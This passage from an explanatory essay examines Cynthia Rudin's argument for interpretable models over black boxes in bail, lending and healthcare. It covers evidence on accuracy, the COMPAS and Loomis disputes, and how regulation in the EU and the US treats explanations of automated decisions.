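The authors prove that several kinds of noise increase the variance. They also prove that good models make up a larger fraction of shallow decision trees than of deep ones. This second proof assumes that each leaf of every good tree classifies clearly more people correctly than incorrectly, and that the data include enough useless features. They found the same pattern when they computed these fractions for 19 datasets. Rudin told AIhub in 2026 that these results hold "under very general conditions". The 2023 paper makes a weaker claim, describing the link between noise and large Rashomon sets as "mostly supported by experiments".

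Noise favours simple models most when data are scarce, because in the 2023 paper's bound on the gap between performance on training cases and on new cases, the term that contains the variance shrinks as the dataset grows. In the example above, with everything else equal, about 2.1 times as many cases would cancel the effect of the added noise on that term. A bank with tens of millions of records may therefore be able to support a more complex model than a county court. "Simpler" here also means a smaller class of models, which people may still be unable to follow. When the researchers added noise to data for boosted trees, the best number of trees went down, but a model with fewer boosted trees can still be a black box.

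The theory does explain why building an interpretable model can be easier than explaining a black box. Rudin and colleagues point out that a finished black box always gives the same output for the same input, so copying it with a simple model means fitting a complicated target with no noise, which generally loses accuracy. A model trained to predict the real outcomes does not have to reproduce all that detail, much of which may not help with new cases.

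### Evidence from outside Rudin's group

Most of the evidence so far comes from Rudin and her collaborators. She complains that researchers tune their own algorithms carefully and competing ones poorly, which makes small differences look large. Researchers who promote interpretable models could make the same mistake, so independent comparisons are important.

The main recent comparisons support Rudin on tabular data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) says a systematic comparison by Kruschel and colleagues provides "strong evidence against the presumed trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability, but notes that it left out several kinds of interpretable model. The Kruschel comparison focused on generalized additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also finds these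 models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly on small datasets, but says they lose accuracy when many features interact.

Suppose there were only two blood types, equally common, and a transfusion failed whenever the donor's type differed from the patient's. Knowing only one person's type would not help a doctor predict the outcome. An additive model, which adds points for the donor's type to points for the patient's type, cannot separate matches from mismatches, whatever points it uses. A decision tree with four leaves can, and so can a single rule if the analyst adds a column that records whether the types match. Rudin would presumably call adding that column part of preparing the data. But the analyst has to know which column to add, and when five or six features interact in an unknown way, a large neural network may find the pattern before the analyst does. *Explainable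 AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of earlier reviews, describes a real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability under similar conditions, when the true relationship is complex and there are enough data, spread widely enough, to learn it.

Average accuracy can also hide errors that are concentrated in one group. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that additive models with few features often have higher loss for minority classes than those with more features. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the model's accuracy for that group falls by ten points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. The comparison on the FICO data could not have detected such a drop. The same paper shows three additive models of the COMPAS data that are about equally accurate but "tell very different stories" about it. Each model accurately shows how it makes its own predictions, but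 a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for an explanation of crime.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, goes further than she did in 2019 and says that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. This looks too strong. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) credits ModernNCA, which uses deep learning to find similar past cases, with state-of-the-art results on tables, though its lead may be very small. The best test of Rudin's claim will probably come from tabular foundation models, networks trained in advance on many tables and then applied to new ones. These need not be black boxes. One of them, GAMformer, produces the curves of an additive model, which people can read.

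### Images and language

Rudin's theory gives much less reason to expect simple models to be accurate on photographs. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so the outcome has no noise, and she accepts that deep networks have transformed this kind of problem. For these problems, she claims that designers can build some interpretability into the network itself without losing accuracy.

During training, a layer added to the bird-identifying network picks out parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, the network measures how closely its parts resemble each prototype, multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each species. It chooses the species with the highest total, so the comparisons a user sees are the ones that produced the answer. Rudin reports that such networks are harder to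 train but approximately as accurate as the ones they were built from.

The weak point is that the network also learns what counts as similar. A user can see that it matched one throat to another, but not whether it matched them by colour, texture or lighting. Part of Rudin's complaint about saliency maps therefore applies to her own network.

Rudin's claim has become slightly weaker for medical images. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a keynote by Rudin, describes a black box that predicted breast cancer years in advance from mammograms. Rudin's team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, which nobody had recognized as a sign of future cancer. They replaced its opaque parts with an explicit comparison of the two sides, and the simpler model "performed nearly as well". Whether that is good enough depends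 on how many cancers the simpler model would miss, and the report gives no figures. In 2019, Rudin answered people who value black boxes for finding hidden patterns by saying that an interpretable model might find the same ones. This case complicates that answer, because the black box found the pattern first and the team had to study the model to learn what to build.

Language models are the hardest case for Rudin's argument. She groups language with images as a problem without noise, which is doubtful because the next word in a text is rarely certain. Yet very large models predict it much better than small ones, probably because they learn from enormous amounts of text. This suggests that noise leads to simple models only when data are limited. In any case, Rudin told AIhub that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for language models, so she has no interpretable competitor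 to put forward.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that fixes in advance which concepts a model has and how its outputs can be traced to them, so that both stay the same across training runs.

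## Should the law require interpretable models?

Even if an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box, a company may not want to sell it. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin writes that she sees no way around this except policy, and suggests two possible rules. The first would forbid organizations to use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The second, weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Rudin thinks the weaker rule might have a similar effect, because companies would have to try interpretable methods and would risk criticism if they did so carelessly.

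Rudin later made the ban more specific in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for one of the AI forums that US Senator Chuck Schumer held in 2023. The ban would apply only to structured data with uncertain outcomes, and would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She would allow exceptions for models that are always right and for cases where people can easily check the result.

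### One point of accuracy

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a black box that is right in 74% of cases, and the best interpretable model anyone has found is right in 73%. Under a literal reading of the ban, the hospital can buy the black box because the two models do not perform equally well, but the purchase is illegal if the regulator treats gaps of up to one percentage point as equal. The 2019 paper sets no tolerance, so it leaves open the cases people would argue about most. Under the reporting rule, the seller publishes both figures, and the hospital decides whether one more correct prediction per hundred patients justifies using a model its doctors cannot understand.

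Someone also has to measure the difference in accuracy between the two models. If they disagree about a tenth of the patients, a test on 1,000 patients measures that difference to within about two percentage points. Reducing the margin of error to one point takes about 4,000 cases, more than a small hospital or county court may have. The result also depends on whose patients are in the test and on whether a missed illness counts the same as a false alarm.

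Rudin would put the burden on sellers, who could offer a black box only when no transparent model exists for the task. But failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists, and a company that would rather sell its black box has little reason to search hard. The reporting rule has the same weakness, although competitors could at least try to beat the published figure.

An independent examiner would help with both rules. In her statement for Schumer's forum, Rudin notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, already tests face-recognition algorithms that anyone can submit. She suggests expanding the programme. If such an agency kept its test data private, academics could submit interpretable models and the agency could compare them with a company's black box. This is probably the most workable version of either rule.

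### Why companies prefer black boxes

Rudin argues that companies profit from keeping their models secret. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could use a short public formula instead. The three-rule CORELS model performs about as well as COMPAS, but she sees no clear way to make money from it. Companies also don't necessarily suffer for their mistakes. A prisoner may serve years too long because of an error in a complicated score, while the company that designed it loses nothing. Rudin compares this to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

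Her other example is BreezoMeter, a company whose air-quality model Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as "good" and ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin writes that the public will never learn what went wrong, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result. The case supports her point about incentives, but people discovered the error by comparing the predictions with other models and with the ash, which did not require understanding the model. She also concedes that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been forced to publish it.

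Rudin accepts that a ban on black box models could, if too broad, reduce industry's participation in areas where machine learning would benefit society. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public, and expects academics and charitable foundations to take an interest. This could work for a bail score that changes little from year to year, but it is harder to see who would maintain a medical model that needs new data every few months.

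Companies also defend secrecy by saying that people would game a public model. Rudin replies that a model people can game was probably badly designed, since whatever improves a credit score ought to make the borrower more creditworthy. Her reply holds only if the model's features cause the outcome. A borrower might raise a score by moving debt between accounts without becoming more likely to repay. Elsewhere in the paper, Rudin says that models of reoffending are purely predictive and their features need not be causes. Her reply works better for her own criminal-justice models, because nobody can change their age or erase past arrests.

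Another defence relies on counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. For example, a loan applicant might be told "you would have qualified with $1,000 less debt". These explanations avoid Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong, because the lender can run the black box on the changed application and confirm the claim. Rudin objects that the most useful counterfactual is the one the applicant can act on most easily. The lender does not know whether this person would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job, and the applicant may not know until they try.

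The lender also has many counterfactuals to choose from. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in a German credit dataset. When they generated some for a typical person using one model, fewer than half also worked for a second model, even though both models had made the same decision about that person. A refused applicant who follows the advice could therefore be refused again if the lender has since replaced its model. With an interpretable model, applicants who can read it can look for the easiest route to approval themselves, although the lender still can't learn from the model what they would find easy.

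### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is Rudin's main example of the harm done by secrecy, but part of her original case against it was wrong or at least badly worded. She wrote in the 2019 paper that computing COMPAS requires "130+ factors". Equivant (formerly Northpointe), which owns COMPAS, had already rejected a similar claim in January 2018. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk assessment has "six inputs only", and most of the questionnaire's 137 items concern a person's needs, such as treatment, and do not affect the risk score.

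Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) still described COMPAS as using up to 137 variables in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. After the company objected, Rudin and colleagues conceded in a published reply that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of them.

The figures of six and 26 differ mainly because several of the inputs each combine many answers. The violence score combines two ages with three subscales. The 2020 article counts 26 questionnaire items behind those subscales: nine for history of violence, five for past noncompliance and 12 for work and education. The two ages and three subscales make five inputs, not six, and the company's own guide also lists five for this score. The confusion persists in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a county jail, which says that COMPAS combines 137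 questions to produce its risk classifications.

The number of entries matters because, Rudin argues, longer questionnaires make typing errors more likely. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in n entries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Entries | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 3 (age, sex and prior offences, as in the CORELS rules) | 3% |
| 6 (if each COMPAS input were a single answer) | 6% |
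| 26 (items behind the violence score) | 23% |
| 130 (the 2019 paper's figure) | 73% |

On her assumptions, Rudin is therefore right that more than half of all questionnaires would contain an error, but most of those errors could not affect the violence score. Still, 23% of questionnaires would contain an error that could affect it, which is a lot for a decision about someone's freedom. However, the 1% error rate is an assumption, and real errors are not independent, since one wrong criminal record can make several answers wrong. Many errors would also leave the final score unchanged, because COMPAS reports it only as a whole number from one to ten.

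Errors also occur with short models, and a single one can matter more. Under the CORELS rules, if a clerk records four prior offences for a 30-year-old who has three, the prediction changes from no arrest to arrest. Rudin, Wang and Coker mention an error in a transparent scoring system that led to the release of a dangerous person, who committed a murder while on bail. But a defendant's lawyer can recalculate a public score in a minute. Their 2020 article also discusses a man named Rodríguez, who was denied parole after someone miscalculated his COMPAS score. When the formula is secret, a prisoner may be able to point out a wrong answer on the questionnaire but cannot show how much it changed the result.

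Eric Loomis raised this problem in court. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, among other reasons, when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement. Loomis argued that because the formula was secret, he couldn't check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin or from another state.

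In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided that judges observe certain limits and that other factors independently support the sentence. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the developer would not disclose the "trade secret" algorithm. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the questions and answers in his report. That would let him find a typing error, but not a wrong weight or a mistake in the calculation. The court required reports to warn judges that the developer had claimed trade secrecy to withhold how the scores are calculated. The developer later said that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that "the agency" does not include the person being scored.

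Secrecy also makes it harder for a judge to add information that the model lacks. Rudin reports that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. Suppose a defendant has just finished a drug treatment programme, which the score also ignores. Under the public points system described earlier, a defendant with two points has a 73.1% risk of arrest. A judge who thinks the programme should take off one point can lower that to 50%. With COMPAS, the judge doesn't know how much each factor counts and has to guess at an adjustment, ignore the score or accept it unchanged.

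This shows that a readable score lets judges adjust it sensibly, but they may still adjust it badly. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a response to the 2020 article, argues that publishing a simple formula is not enough, because the score only informs a decision, and no equation exists for the decision itself. A court could publish every weight in its risk model and still have no rule for when a 50% risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

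### Testing instead of understanding

Many critics of Rudin's position would rather the law required proof that a model works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts this standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it helps, because they have evidence that the drugs work. If a black box finds more cancers than an interpretable model in a careful trial, more patients will die if the law keeps it out of hospitals.

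Other writers apply the same reasoning to explanations. Hatherley and colleagues cite Durán and Jongsma (2021) for the view that information about a system's reliability can help doctors justify accepting or overriding its output, and Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) for the point that explaining an output does not show that it is true. The second point also applies to interpretable models, because a doctor can follow every step of a short scoring system and still cannot tell whether its predictions are good without testing it.

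Rudin also wants careful testing with published results, so the disagreement is about whether testing is enough. The comparison with drugs is weak in two ways. A pill has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a model's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys new X-ray machines. Hospitals can deal with this by testing the model again on their own patients. A trial also measures a model's average performance, which doesn't help a person whose record contains a data-entry error. This problem is harder to solve by testing, and it matters most in courts and banks, where the person affected may want to challenge the result.

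The two sides are closer on the ban than this suggests. The ban applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well, and in that case London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box. They disagree when the black box is slightly better, which brings back the question of tolerance. If Rudin is right about noisy data, a claim she repeated to AIhub in August 2026, such cases will be rare in lending, criminal justice and much of healthcare, and the ban would remove most black boxes from those fields with little loss of performance.

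Bordt and colleagues, who prefer direct tests of a black box to its owner's explanations, take a middle position. They warn that even an examiner with the code and training data would need a lot of staff and money, and that the owner would keep some freedom to manipulate the system. If society is unwilling to allow the owner any such discretion, they write, the only solution is to forbid the black box and use an interpretable or otherwise constrained model. This gives lawmakers a better test than the size of the stakes alone, because it also depends on whether the owner's interests conflict with those of the person affected. They often do when a bank refuses an applicant, but usually don't when a hospital treats a patient.

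Testing can also depend on disclosure. In the statement for Schumer's forum, Rudin describes software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse DNA mixtures. A federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, concerns about the software's accuracy emerged, and the office eventually stopped using it. The case is a good argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that the software had to be simple.

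### The law in late 2026

European law regulates what people can find out about a decision more than what kind of model made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. Explanations appear only in a non-binding recital, not in the article itself. Rudin complained in 2019 that even if the law did require an explanation, nobody knew whether it had to be accurate or complete.

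The EU Court of Justice partly answered Rudin in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests, a procedure Loomis did not have. The words "actually applied" come close to Rudin's demand for faithfulness, but the court also accepts counterfactual explanations, which can be produced for a black box.

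Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions made with human involvement. The Act as adopted in 2024 set the right to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. If they are postponed, it is doubtful that anyone could use the right before those rules apply.

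US lenders have faced a stricter rule for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, and a low score is not a sufficient reason. Under the official commentary, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. A lender whose model is a short list of rules can read the reasons from the model, but a lender using a neural network has to rely on post-hoc methods, which often disagree with each other. Strict enforcement could therefore push lenders towards interpretable models without a ban on black boxes, but regulators would need a way to tell a true reason from a merely plausible one.

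None of these laws requires an interpretable model, even when one is just as accurate, and none requires companies to report how well interpretable models perform. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who argues that lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Like Rudin, Kayser-Bril argues that the market has not produced these models because nobody will pay for a few conditions they could apply in their head.
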